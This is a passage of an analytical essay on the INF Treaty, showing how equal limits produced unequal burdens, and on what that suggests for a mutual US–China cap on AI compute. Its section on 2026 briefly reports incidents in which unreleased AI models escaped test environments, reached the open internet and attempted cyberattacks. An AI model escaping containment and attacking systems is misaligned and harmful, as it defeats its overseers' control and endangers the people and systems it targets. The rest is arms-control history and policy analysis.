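# Equal Terms and Unequal Burdens in the 1987 INF Treaty, and What They Suggest for a Mutual Compute Cap

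## The missile dispute, the treaty and the question about AI compute

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was an arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in August 2019. Article I obliged each party to "eliminate its intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles, not have such systems thereafter" (U.S. State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*). Both countries had the same limit of zero, but the Soviet Union had to destroy more missiles because it had built more. By June 1991 it had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, a ratio of a little over two to one, according to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012),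 a history published by the Brookings Institution.

Article II defines an intermediate-range missile, or INF missile, as a ground-launched missile with a range of more than 1,000 and no more than 5,500 kilometers. Shorter-range missiles, the treaty's second class, have ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometers. Both classes include ballistic missiles, which a rocket launches on an arc, and cruise missiles, which fly on wings like small pilotless aircraft. The 5,500-kilometer limit matches the one in SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, which treated any land-based ballistic missile with a longer range as intercontinental. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty* notes that the two sides made clear during ratification in 1988 that the ban covered missiles in both classes even if they carried conventional explosives.

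INF missiles were regional weapons. The Soviet missiles could reach Western Europe and much of Asia, but no part of the United States except Alaska. The American missiles could reach Soviet territory only from allied countries, so the dispute between the two superpowers took place largely in West German, British and Italian politics.

### The SS-20 and NATO's decision of 1979

The Soviet Union had aimed missiles of this kind at Western Europe for two decades without causing much public alarm. The older types, the SS-4 and SS-5, carried one warhead each and were not very accurate. They were mostly immobile and hard to hide, and their liquid fuel made them slow to prepare for launch. NATO could hope to detect the preparations through US reconnaissance and destroy the missiles before they left the ground.

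In the mid-1970s the Soviet military began to replace them with the SS-20, which ended most of those hopes. The SS-20 carried three warheads that could each strike a different target. Its solid fuel made it quicker to prepare for launch. It traveled on a vehicle, and its crew could hide it until they raised it to fire. With a range of about 5,000 kilometers, it could hit most West European capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union, and China, Japan and South Korea from bases farther east.

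As Bohlen and colleagues recount, US officials at first thought that American intercontinental weapons and nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe already countered the new SS-20 missile. The pressure to respond came from West Germany. In a speech in late 1977, its chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pointed out that SALT II would codify parity, or rough equality of overall strategic strength, between the two superpowers. The American lead in intercontinental weapons had offset the Soviet advantage in Europe, but once those forces were level, nothing would offset the SS-20. NATO ministers used much the same reasoning two years later, warning that Soviet superiority in regional missiles exposed a gap in NATO's range of nuclear responses and so could "cast doubt on the credibility of the Alliance's deterrent strategy".

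The ministers met in Brussels on 12 December 1979 and chose what became the "dual-track" policy. The United States would offer to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. Meanwhile, it would prepare to place 572 new single-warhead missiles in Europe, starting at the end of 1983, if the talks failed. Of these, 108 were Pershing II ballistic missiles, which would replace an older Pershing model in West Germany, and 464 were ground-launched cruise missiles. West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands agreed to host the missiles. The West German government had insisted that it not be the only host.

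At that point the American missiles were not ready to deploy. The Pershing II then in development had a range of only about 800 kilometers, and engineers had to extend it to roughly 1,800 before it could reach targets well inside the Soviet Union. The cruise missile was a naval weapon, the Tomahawk, which the Air Force still had to mount on a truck. The 1979 dual-track decision therefore set deployed Soviet missiles against planned American ones. Any count of who gives up more depends on the baseline, meaning the holdings or plans from which reductions are measured.

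The communiqué also required the limits in any agreement to embody "de jure equality both in ceilings and in rights". This is formal equality, in which each party has the same written limit and the same rights, whatever it must do to comply. The principle does not cover burden, which is what a party must destroy, or give up building, to reach the limit. This omission favored NATO, because the Soviet Union had the missiles and an equal low limit would cut mainly into Soviet forces.

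### From the zero option to the last missile

On 18 November 1981 Reagan announced the American opening position, the zero option. The United States would cancel its Pershing II and cruise missile deployments if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. Formal talks opened in Geneva twelve days later. The proposal was popular with the European public, but most analysts thought Moscow would never trade real missiles for planned ones. Bohlen and colleagues write that some of the proposal's supporters in Washington seem to have backed it for that reason, because they did not want an agreement. The American delegation presented a draft treaty on these lines in February 1982, and the Soviet delegation rejected it.

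Two years of meetings brought the sides little closer to agreement. In November 1983 the first American missiles arrived in Britain and West Germany, and on 23 November the Soviet delegation walked out. No INF talks took place in 1984, but the deployments went ahead on schedule.

In January 1985 the two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Andrei Gromyko, agreed to restart talks, which resumed that March alongside negotiations on intercontinental weapons and missile defense. Gorbachev came to power at about the same time. For a while the Soviet side tied progress on INF missiles to progress in the other two negotiations, but in October 1985 Gorbachev suggested that a separate INF agreement might be possible. In October 1986 he and Reagan met at Reykjavik in Iceland and settled on a limit of 100 INF warheads each, with none in Europe. The Soviet Union would have kept its 100 in Asia and the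 United States its 100 at home. Moscow then linked INF missiles to missile defense again, and did not drop the link for good until 28 February 1987.

On 22 July 1987 Gorbachev accepted zero worldwide for both INF missiles and shorter-range missiles. The treaty he signed in December therefore went further than the proposal his predecessors had dismissed in 1982. Historians attribute the Soviet shift to the country's economy, Gorbachev himself and the American missiles by then in Europe, but they differ over how much weight each deserves.

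The US Senate consented to the treaty on 27 May 1988, and it entered into force on 1 June. The parties had eighteen months to destroy their shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors from the other side watching. The United States finished in late April and early May 1991. The Soviet Union destroyed its last declared SS-20 on 11 May, a few weeks before the deadline. Together they eliminated 2,692 missiles.

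Earlier US–Soviet agreements on nuclear weapons had mostly limited future growth. The State Department history *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), 1987* describes the INF Treaty as the first such agreement to require the destruction of existing weapons. A cap on AI compute could likewise make a country shut down computing capacity it already has, or only stop it from building more.

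### What a compute cap would limit

In AI, compute means the capacity of specialized chips to train and run models. A model learns from data during training and runs each time someone uses it. Compute also means the amount of calculation a job uses, counted in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. In a 2026 piece for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, David Feith gives the usual explanation for governments' interest in compute, that a developer with more advanced chips can train larger models, run more experiments and put more powerful systems into service.

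A compute cap is an agreed limit on this resource. Its authors could set it on the number of chips that a country holds, on the compute that its laboratories may spend on research, or on the size of any single training run. The most detailed proposal so far concentrates on training runs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to prevent the creation of AI far beyond human ability. The draft would:

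- require monitoring of any training run above 10^22 operations;
- prohibit further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations;
- prohibit all training above 10^24 operations.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would cover every cluster of chips with the combined power of sixteen H100s, a chip that the US company Nvidia released in 2022. The coalition would verify the limits by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them.

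These numbers would be identical for every signatory, as zero was in 1987, but the signatories would start from very different places. A 2026 policy paper from Anthropic, a US AI company, cites an estimate that puts the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, at about 4% of that of Nvidia, its US counterpart, in 2026, The Decoder reported. Anthropic was arguing for protecting the American lead, so it had reason to choose a striking figure. The estimate also compares only the two companies, so it leaves out any imported chips in Chinese data centers. Still, there is no serious dispute that the United States has far more compute than China.

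Which country would bear the larger burden depends on how negotiators write the cap. A ceiling, meaning the same limit on each country's total holdings, would force only the United States to cut if it were set between the two countries' present levels. A freeze would let both countries keep the chips they have but add none, which would hold China in second place.

### Why the treaty came up again in 2026

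By early October 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three of the main US developers, had all called for slower development of the most advanced AI. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) connect these calls to several incidents in which powerful unreleased models escaped companies' closed test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. Deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed is usually called pacing. A country that paces alone may lose ground to a rival that does not, so the discussion turned to a deal with China. Goldstein and Salib assume that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second.

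The two governments have moved somewhat closer through two agreements, neither of which limits compute. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. In November President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

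Both supporters and skeptics of such a limit cite Cold War precedents. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (September 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on US–Russia arms control at the State Department and later led US–China AI policy at the White House, argues that most US–Soviet agreements came when the two countries were at parity and kept them there. The INF Treaty was an exception. McGuire writes that it "heavily favored the United States" and cites the totals of 1,846 and 846 missiles as evidence. The treaty is therefore one of the few precedents for an agreement with equal terms and a lopsided result. The same history makes such a limit less attractive to Beijing. According to another Council on Foreign Relations article, the Chinese government would regard any limit on its AI as arms control, which it distrusts partly because negotiations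 weakened the Soviet Union's position.

Some analysts reject the comparison altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy, or NIPP (2026), a US think tank, calls applying the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to AI a "category error" because AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons. The objection seems weaker against a cap on compute than against a cap on AI as such, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can at least try to count. It is stronger when applied to what a country would give up. An SS-20 had only one use, but a data center has many, so a country that gave up compute would lose ordinary business along with any military advantage.

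In 1987 the Soviet Union held more of the missiles in question and was also falling behind in the wider contest. Today the United States holds more compute and China is trying to catch up, so neither country clearly matches the Soviet position. An equal ceiling would require the United States to make the larger cut, while a freeze would require China to stop catching up. Either way, one side would have to accept terms that are equal on paper but place most of the burden on it. The Soviet government accepted such terms, but it is an open question whether either government today has similar reasons to do so.

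## How a limit of zero turned unequal arsenals into unequal cuts

One short formula covers the INF result and every other common limit on two unequal arsenals. Suppose a treaty sets a ceiling L on what each party may hold, and a party holds H missiles when the treaty takes effect. If H is above L, the party must destroy the difference. If H is at or below L, it destroys nothing and may even build more. Its burden is the larger of zero and H − L:

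burden = max(0, H − L)

When L is zero, a party's burden is everything it has. That was 1,846 missiles for the Soviet Union and 846 for the United States, so the same limit required the Soviet Union to eliminate 1,000 more missiles.

### Four equal rules

Negotiators could have written other rules that also treat the parties equally. Applied to the totals that the two sides eventually destroyed, four of them give these results:

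| Rule | Soviet cut | US cut | Soviet missiles left | US missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for each party | 1,846 | 846 | 0 | 0 |
| A ceiling of 846 for each party | 1,000 | 0 | 846 | 846 |
| Each party destroys half | 923 | 423 | 923 | 423 |
| Each party destroys 846 | 846 | 846 | 1,000 | 0 |

The ceiling of 846 leaves both parties with equal forces, halving cuts both arsenals by the same percentage, and subtracting 846 from each destroys the same number on both sides. Each rule is unequal by the other two measures. A limit of zero does slightly better because both parties keep nothing and give up 100 percent, so only the numbers destroyed are unequal.

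Parties that start with unequal arsenals can make equal cuts or end with equal forces, but not both. The Soviet Union began with 1,000 more missiles than the United States, so the difference between the two cuts and the difference between the two remaining forces always add up to 1,000. A limit of zero leaves the forces equal but requires the Soviet Union to cut 1,000 more missiles. If both sides cut the same number and the United States is left with none, the Soviet Union keeps 1,000. If each side halves its arsenal, the Soviet Union cuts 500 more missiles than the United States and still has 500 more.

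Any common ceiling of 846 or lower would have required the Soviet Union to cut 1,000 more missiles than the United States, but the ratio between the cuts falls as the ceiling falls. At a ceiling of 800, the cuts would have been 1,046 and 46, or nearly 23 to one. At 400, they would have been 1,446 and 446, a little over three to one. A ceiling of zero required the largest cuts from both sides, but its ratio of 2.2 to one was the lowest that any common ceiling could produce from these holdings.

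### Where the gap of 1,000 came from

The US On-Site Inspection Agency, which inspected the eliminations, listed them by type. The figures below come from its *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

| Missile | Class | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | INF | 654 | |
| SS-4 | INF | 149 | |
| SS-5 | INF | 6 | |
| SSC-X-4 (cruise missile, never deployed) | INF | 80 | |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | INF | | 443 |
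| Pershing II | INF | | 234 |
| SS-12 | Shorter-range | 718 | |
| SS-23 | Shorter-range | 239 | |
| Pershing IA | Shorter-range | | 169 |
| Total | | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet Union destroyed 889 INF missiles and the United States 677, a ratio of 1.3 to one. For shorter-range missiles the numbers were 957 and 169, or 5.7 to one. In total, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States. INF missiles, the class that had caused the dispute, accounted for 212 of that difference, and shorter-range missiles, which negotiators added near the end, accounted for 788. The zero option of 1981 would not have banned shorter-range missiles, though the American draft treaty of February 1982 put some constraints on them. In April 1987, Gorbachev himself proposed eliminating them.

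The United States gave up even less in that second class than the size of its cut suggests. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States Of America And The Union Of Soviet Socialist Republics* reproduces the data the parties exchanged on their forces as of 1 November 1987. The Soviet Union had 387 shorter-range missiles deployed and 539 in storage or elsewhere off its operating bases. The United States had none deployed and 170 in storage, all of them Pershing IAs, the older model that the Pershing II had replaced in American units. The United States mainly gave up the chance to build new shorter-range missiles.

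That chance had some value, because a common ceiling does not have to be low. In February 1986 the United States had proposed equal limits on shorter-range missiles, set at the Soviet level of 1 January 1982 or below. At the 1982 level, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy only the missiles it had added since then, while the United States could have built up to the same number. In 1987 the United States was still willing to leave these missiles out of the ban. Bohlen and colleagues explain that the European allies would then have had to accept new American missiles to match the Soviet ones. The allies preferred zero after years of protest over the Pershing II and the cruise missile.

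The treaty looks more lopsided when launchers are counted instead of missiles. The data exchange listed 845 Soviet launchers and 283 American ones, a ratio of about three to one. This is partly because an American cruise missile launcher carried four missiles, so the United States needed fewer launchers for the same number of weapons.

The ratio was wider still in warheads, because each SS-20 carried three and each American missile carried one. A tally in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*, published when the leaders signed the treaty, implies about 1,575 warheads on deployed Soviet missiles and 364 on American ones, or 4.3 to one. The newspaper relied on outside estimates, some of which were wrong. For example, it counted at most 140 deployed Soviet shorter-range missiles, while the official data listed 387. The official data still give a similar ratio. It would have been 4.2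 to one if all 470 deployed Soviet INF missiles had been SS-20s, and it was somewhat lower because some were single-warhead SS-4s.

*Five Years without the INF Treaty* (Chekov, 2024), a Russian account, attributes the imbalance mainly to the Soviet Union's large reserves of missiles that crews would have deployed only just before or during a war. By this count, the Soviet Union destroyed 667 deployed and 1,169 non-deployed missiles, while the United States destroyed 442 deployed and 404 non-deployed ones. The 442 includes 72 West German Pershing IAs that the treaty did not cover.

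The data exchange supports a weaker version of this. It lists 857 deployed Soviet missiles and 429 American ones. The Soviet Union also had 979 non-deployed missiles and the United States 430, counting the 84 undeployed SSC-X-4s that Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* includes in the Soviet total. (The number of SSC-X-4s had fallen to 80 by June 1988.) Reserves therefore account for 549 of the total gap of 977 missiles, a little over half. The rest of the gap is in deployed missiles, of which the Soviet Union had about twice as many.

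### Existing missiles against planned ones

All these calculations use the forces that existed at signing. They would have given very different results in 1981, when the American missiles were still in planning.

Under the zero option, the United States would have given up 572 planned missiles but none that it already held. Washington preferred to measure its burden by the planned missiles, but it was offering Moscow only a promise not to build them.

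The value of such a promise depends on how likely the plan is to go ahead. According to Bohlen and colleagues, most analysts believed that the Soviet leadership expected public opposition in the five host countries to stop the deployments. As a hypothetical example, a government that gave the plan an even chance would value its cancellation at about half of the 572 warheads, or 286. A government that expected the protesters to win would value it at close to zero and would see little reason to make concessions for it. Plans are also a difficult baseline because a state can announce a bigger program than it means to build and then get credit for canceling the excess.

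The deployments that began in November 1983 removed most of this uncertainty. By November 1987 the United States had 429 INF missiles deployed and another 260 elsewhere. The proposed limit was still zero, but the American burden, measured by missiles held, had risen from nothing to several hundred. The Soviet burden had also changed, because SS-20 deployments continued throughout the first round of talks. If Moscow had accepted the zero option in 1982, the cuts would have looked far more one-sided than those in the 1987 treaty.

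Even the planned figure of 572 was not quite comparable with the inspectors' later count. NATO had announced 108 Pershing IIs, but the United States destroyed 234. Richter explains that the announced number covered only missiles ready on launchers, while the treaty also covered reserves, maintenance spares and missiles stored in the United States. The larger total caused some concern in the West German government when it came out in 1987. The broader count is also why the United States destroyed 677 INF missiles, more than the 572 it had planned to deploy, although it had not finished deploying them.

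### The rival offers

The table below compares the main numerical offers the two sides exchanged between 1982 and 1987, counted in warheads on INF missiles. It uses the planned 572 warheads for the United States and 1,435 for the Soviet Union, the number that newspaper estimates from December 1987 imply for deployed SS-20s and SS-4s. Soviet forces were different in 1982 and 1983, so the Soviet columns show how the offers compare with each other but do not show what Moscow would have scrapped in those years.

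| Offer | Soviet warheads given up | US warheads given up | Soviet warheads left | US warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk in the woods", 1982 | 940 | 272 | 495 | 300 |
| US offer of 450 each, early 1983 | 985 | 122 | 450 | 450 |
| US offer of 420 each, autumn 1983 | 1,015 | 152 | 420 | 420 |
| Soviet "equal reductions", autumn 1983 | 572 | 572 | 863 | 0 |
| 100 each, US draft of 1987 | 1,335 | 472 | 100 | 100 |
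| Zero | 1,435 | 572 | 0 | 0 |

The first offer was informal. The chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, discussed it privately in mid-1982, in what became known as the walk in the woods. Each side would have been allowed 75 INF launchers in Europe, and the Soviet Union could have kept up to 90 SS-20s in Asia. The equal launcher limit in Europe would still have allowed unequal numbers of warheads, with 300 on 75 American launchers carrying four cruise missiles each and 225 on 75 SS-20s.

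In exchange for that advantage, the United States would have given up the Pershing II entirely and kept only its slower and more vulnerable cruise missiles. The Office of the Secretary of Defense objected that Moscow could still deploy ballistic missiles in Europe while Washington could not. The formula had no support in Moscow either, and the delegations never took it up formally.

The American offers of 1983 set the ceiling in warheads and applied it worldwide. This avoided the problem with launchers but created a similar one for missiles, because a limit of 420 warheads allowed 420 American missiles but only 140 SS-20s. Negotiators who agree on zero do not have to agree on a unit for the limit, because a party with no missiles also has no launchers or warheads. They may still disagree about who is giving up more.

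The Soviet Union responded in the autumn of 1983 by proposing "equal reductions", in which it would remove 572 warheads if the United States canceled all 572 of its planned missiles. On the 1987 figures, these identical cuts would have left the Soviet Union with 863 warheads and the United States with none. In the table's rows for 450, 420, 100 and zero, the Soviet cut exceeds the American one by the same 863. The American offers removed this initial difference by making the cuts unequal, while the Soviet offer preserved it in the remaining forces.

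The Soviet offer also had the baseline problem. It seemed generous in Moscow because the Soviet Union would give up existing warheads, while the United States would mostly give up future ones. But the Soviet military was already replacing its old SS-4s with SS-20s, so it could presumably have met part of the cut with missiles it was going to retire anyway.

The Reykjavik limit of 100 warheads each, which the United States wrote into its draft treaty of March 1987, would have required the Soviet Union to make 93 percent of the cut it faced under a limit of zero. In one respect, though, the equal terms favored the Soviet Union, because the right to keep 100 warheads would have been much more useful to it. Neither side could have based the missiles in Europe. SS-20s in Soviet Asia could still have reached China and Japan, whereas American missiles in the United States would have had almost no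 targets within range.

### Two doctrines of equality

Soviet officials had already resisted the idea that the side with larger forces should cut more. In 1973 NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on troops and conventional weapons in central Europe. The West called the talks Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions. The Soviet side rejected the word "balanced" because it implied that the Warsaw Pact, which had the larger forces, should cut more than NATO. The two sides agreed on a longer official title without the word, but hardly anyone used that title.

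The proposals in Vienna followed the same pattern as the later missile offers. NATO wanted a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops for each alliance. The Warsaw Pact proposed equal cuts instead, first of 20,000 troops from each side and then of 15 percent of every country's forces. The parties also disagreed about the baseline. In 1976 the Warsaw Pact declared 815,000 ground troops, while NATO estimated that it had 956,000. NATO's ceiling would have required the East to cut 115,000 troops by its own count or 256,000 by NATO's. The negotiators never settled the count, and the talks ended in 1989 without an agreement.

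In the INF talks, the Soviet delegation called its principle "equality and equal security". It meant that the forces threatening each side in Europe should be equal, with British and French forces counted on the Western side. NATO's principle of de jure equality covered only the United States and the Soviet Union. The American delegation concluded from it that if the Soviet Union kept deploying SS-20s, the United States should have the right to match them.

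There is a reasonable case for the Soviet principle, because a government's safety depends on all the weapons aimed at it. A treaty that covers only the two parties' arsenals can leave one party worse off even if it treats both the same. But the parties can't determine "equal security" just by counting weapons. They would first have to agree on which weapons count as threats, and each has an incentive to count too many. De jure equality is much easier to write down and check because it ignores where each side started.

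The treaty followed NATO's principle during the reductions as well as in its final limit. Richter describes the agreement as "reciprocity of results rather than reciprocity of each and every reduction step". Article IV set an intermediate ceiling instead of requiring the parties to destroy missiles one for one. By 29 months after the treaty entered into force, neither side could have more INF missiles, deployed or stored, than would carry 200 warheads.

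The Soviet missiles subject to this ceiling could carry about 2,117 warheads, counting three for each SS-20, and the American ones 677. To get down to 200, the Soviet Union had to eliminate missiles for 1,917 warheads and the United States for 477, a ratio of four to one. The two sides had similar amounts left to destroy only in the last seven months of the three-year schedule, when each had missiles for at most 200 warheads. The gap was wider for shorter-range missiles, which both sides had eighteen months to eliminate. The Soviet Union had to destroy 957 of them, an average of 53 a month, and the United States about nine a month.

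## How the choice of what to count shifted the burden

The totals of 1,846 and 846 cover only the weapons the treaty banned. Both countries had other nuclear weapons that could hit the same targets, and their negotiators argued for years over which of these to include. The Soviet government wanted to count NATO's aircraft and British and French missiles, but not its own missiles in Asia. The United States wanted to count only American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, wherever they were. The treaty mostly follows the American version, and that choice did as much as the limit of zero to make the Soviet cut larger than the American one.

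### Only missiles launched from the ground

The treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) defines the missiles it bans partly by how they are launched. Under Article II, a missile of either class is "a GLBM or a GLCM having a range capability" within the set limits, meaning a ground-launched ballistic missile or a ground-launched cruise missile. The ban therefore does not cover a missile with the same range on a ship, submarine or aircraft. Article VII also let the parties test sea-launched missiles from land, as long as they used fixed launchers that served only for testing and were distinguishable from the banned kind.

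The treaty counted only ground-launched missiles, which suited the United States. Its ground-launched cruise missile was a truck-launched version of the Navy's Tomahawk. The United States destroyed 443 of the ground-launched missiles, but the Navy kept its own. Soviet negotiators saw that the Americans might move the banned missiles to sea. When Gorbachev agreed in July 1987 to eliminate the missiles covered by the treaty, the Soviet side therefore insisted that neither country convert them to other uses, and the United States accepted this. But the treaty set no limit on new missiles for ships and bombers.

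Chekov's figures for what each side had outside the ban in January 1991 cover only cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. The United States had 350 sea-launched and 1,700 air-launched missiles, and the Soviet Union had 146 and 800. The American lead was 2.2 to one, about the same as the Soviet lead in the missiles that the two sides destroyed. The figures date from more than three years after the treaty, so they are only a rough guide to what the negotiators left out.

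Moscow had tried to limit these weapons. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), an official history written for the Senate, records a Soviet proposal of September 1985 to ban cruise missiles with ranges over 600 kilometers. The ban would presumably have covered American missiles at sea and on bombers. It was part of a wider offer on strategic weapons, and the INF Treaty contained nothing like it. According to Chekov, there were hopes that later talks would deal with the exempt missiles. In 1991 each side declared a maximum of 880 sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges over 600 kilometers, but this was more than twice the number of nuclear ones the United States had and six times the Soviet number.

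The Soviet military also worried about what NATO would do next. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Warn NATO Not to Boost Nuclear Forces* reported that, soon after the signing, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, called any increase in the alliance's nuclear forces in Europe "impermissible". He could warn that such an increase would harm future agreements, but the INF Treaty did not forbid it.

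Earlier superpower agreements had also left out important weapons. McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations article describes how SALT I, the 1972 agreement on strategic weapons, froze missile numbers with the Soviet Union ahead but did not limit warheads per missile, where the United States was ahead. The American lead in warheads per missile offset the Soviet lead in missiles. In 1987, by contrast, the Soviet Union gave up more of the weapons the treaty counted and was also behind in those it left out.

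### Aircraft

The first Soviet proposal had a much wider scope. It would have limited the Soviet Union and NATO each to 600 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe, or "intended for use" there, by 1985, and to 300 by 1990. NATO's total would have included aircraft on US carriers in nearby waters. Soviet negotiators argued that the two sides were already in balance on this count.

Counting aircraft made some sense, since many of NATO's could drop nuclear bombs on Soviet territory. The United States objected that these planes had mainly conventional roles, so a nuclear agreement that removed them would also weaken NATO's conventional defenses. US officials also thought the Soviet side exaggerated how many bombs NATO aircraft carried and was wrong to treat a bomb on a plane as equal to a warhead on a missile.

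In July 1985 the Soviet delegation finally named the aircraft it meant. It listed three Soviet bombers, the Backfire, Badger and Blinder, but no Soviet fighters. It listed seven American types for NATO, from the F-111 bomber to the F-16 fighter, plus the French Mirage IV and the British Tornado.

To keep this argument from holding up the talks, the Americans had suggested during the first round that a separate group of experts agree on data about the aircraft, as Bohlen and colleagues recount. The group met weekly for more than a year and reached only preliminary conclusions, but meanwhile the chief negotiators could concentrate on missiles. The United States later offered to discuss equal limits on some American and Soviet land-based aircraft types. The Soviet side mentioned aircraft only briefly in an informal offer of October 1985 and then dropped the subject, so NATO kept all its planes.

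### British and French missiles

The proposed limits of 600 and 300 also included British and French forces. By the Soviet count, Britain and France had 162 missiles, which would have left only 138 of NATO's 300 for all of its aircraft and any American missiles. The limit was the same for both sides, but in practice it would have kept the new American missiles out of Europe and forced the United States to withdraw aircraft.

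Later Soviet offers tied the number of SS-20s in Europe to the British and French forces. In October 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep about 140 SS-20 launchers there, with 420 warheads, to match the roughly 420 warheads that the Soviet Union attributed to Britain and France. By September 1985 the Soviet estimate of British and French forces had risen to 178 missiles and 530 warheads, and Moscow was proposing to keep 178 SS-20s. Under this formula, each British or French addition would have allowed more Soviet missiles, while the United States would still have had none.

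The Soviet government argued that British and French nuclear weapons were available to NATO and ultimately controlled by the United States. The United States replied that Britain and France controlled their own forces and were not parties to the talks. That is a good reason why the United States could not sign away their missiles, but it does not answer the Soviet military concern, because a French warhead would do the same damage regardless of who had negotiated over it. Chekov writes that China also opposed including the two countries because it feared that its own arsenal might be included next.

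Gorbachev gradually gave up the Soviet demand for compensation for British and French forces. In Paris in October 1985, he said an agreement with the United States could leave those forces out, and he offered Britain and France separate talks. In January 1986, he proposed removing all American and Soviet INF missiles from Europe without such compensation, but only if Britain and France promised not to build up their forces. The Soviet delegation dropped that condition in September 1986. Britain and France kept their missiles and continued to modernize them.

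### Europe or the whole world

Another dispute was over whether the agreement should cover only Europe, as the Soviet government wanted. About a third of its INF missiles were east of the Urals, including 162 SS-20s, which Richter says were there to threaten China. A limit of zero in Europe alone would have left those SS-20s in place, with their 486 warheads.

Soviet negotiators said that their SS-20 missiles in Asia countered American air and naval forces in the Pacific. The United States replied that crews could quickly move the missiles west, and that some could reach parts of NATO from where they were. The Soviets offered to keep them east of the 80th meridian, some way past the Urals. In May 1985 Gorbachev also repeated an offer to stop adding missiles in Asia if the "strategic situation" there did not change significantly, but Moscow would have decided whether it had.

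Japanese officials objected that an agreement limited to Europe would make Europeans safer but leave Japan under threat. China also pressed both superpowers for a worldwide ban and linked the Soviet cuts to better relations with Moscow.

The Reykjavik compromise allowed each side 100 warheads outside Europe, which led to a new argument over Alaska. Washington claimed the right to put its 100 there, within range of Soviet territory, and Moscow wanted to prohibit this. The Americans also pointed out that inspectors could check a complete ban more easily than a limit of 100. When Gorbachev gave up the last 100 in July 1987, Japan and China were rid of the missiles aimed at them without giving up anything themselves.

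### Shorter-range missiles and the SS-23

The United States had wanted a limit on shorter-range missiles since the talks opened in 1981, because Soviet ones based in Eastern Europe could hit many of the same targets as the SS-20. At Reykjavik the Soviets offered to freeze both countries' shorter-range missiles at current levels, about 135 for the Soviet Union and none for the United States. The United States insisted on the right to match the Soviet number.

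The United States could conveniently convert Pershing IIs into a shorter-range version, the Pershing IB. Summaries of declassified records by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, show that in June 1987 the US Defense Department proposed giving converted missiles to West Germany. That month the Soviet general Nikolai Chervov told the chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, that he was willing to take a proposal for zero missiles in both classes back to Moscow if the United States destroyed its missiles instead of converting them. The United States agreed, and also promised not to transfer them to other countries. NATO gained more in numbers from the wider ban, but the Soviet Union made sure that no Pershing II could be kept in converted form.

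The wider ban also raised the question of whether to include the SS-23, a new mobile missile that the Soviet military called the Oka. Soviet officials said its range was only 400 kilometers, below the treaty's 500-kilometer floor. American officials said it could fly farther and had to be included.

The treaty avoids the disagreement by listing the SS-23 in Article III among the "existing types of shorter-range missiles". Article VII sets a ballistic missile's range at the greatest distance to which its owner has tested it, but only for missiles not on the list. If the Soviet figure was correct, the SS-23 would have been legal under that rule.

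In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton call the Soviet agreement to give up the SS-23 missile the most controversial development in the negotiations. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to it in principle when George Shultz visited Moscow on 13 April 1987, and Gorbachev confirmed it the next day. Shultz had told him that if the SS-23 stayed, the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe.

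Akhromeyev would normally have attended such a meeting, but he was invited only to the second part, after Gorbachev had made the concession. The next day's newspapers gave the impression that he had been there throughout. Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that critics should ask Akhromeyev why the missile had been given up, since he had sat next to Gorbachev, but the transcripts show that Akhromeyev was not in the room when the missile was discussed.

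The decision meant the military would lose 239 new missiles, and the defense minister, Sergei Sokolov, called it a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, landed a small plane in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with a more loyal minister. According to Akhromeyev's memoirs, officers who criticized the decision at party meetings were threatened with disciplinary action, and the military gave in only about a week before the Washington summit.

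The officers had a reasonable complaint, even apart from how Gorbachev treated them. The United States was planning a new missile, the Follow-on to Lance, with a range of 450 kilometers. It was under the 500-kilometer limit and not on the list, so the treaty allowed it. Chekov disagrees with some Russian experts who believe that Washington gave up this missile in exchange for the SS-23. When Gorbachev complained about the new missile in May 1989, an American diplomat who had taken part in the 1987 talks told him that the talks had not covered a replacement for Lance. The United States canceled the program a year later, after the fall of the Berlin Wall had removed much of the reason for it.

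### West Germany's Pershing IAs

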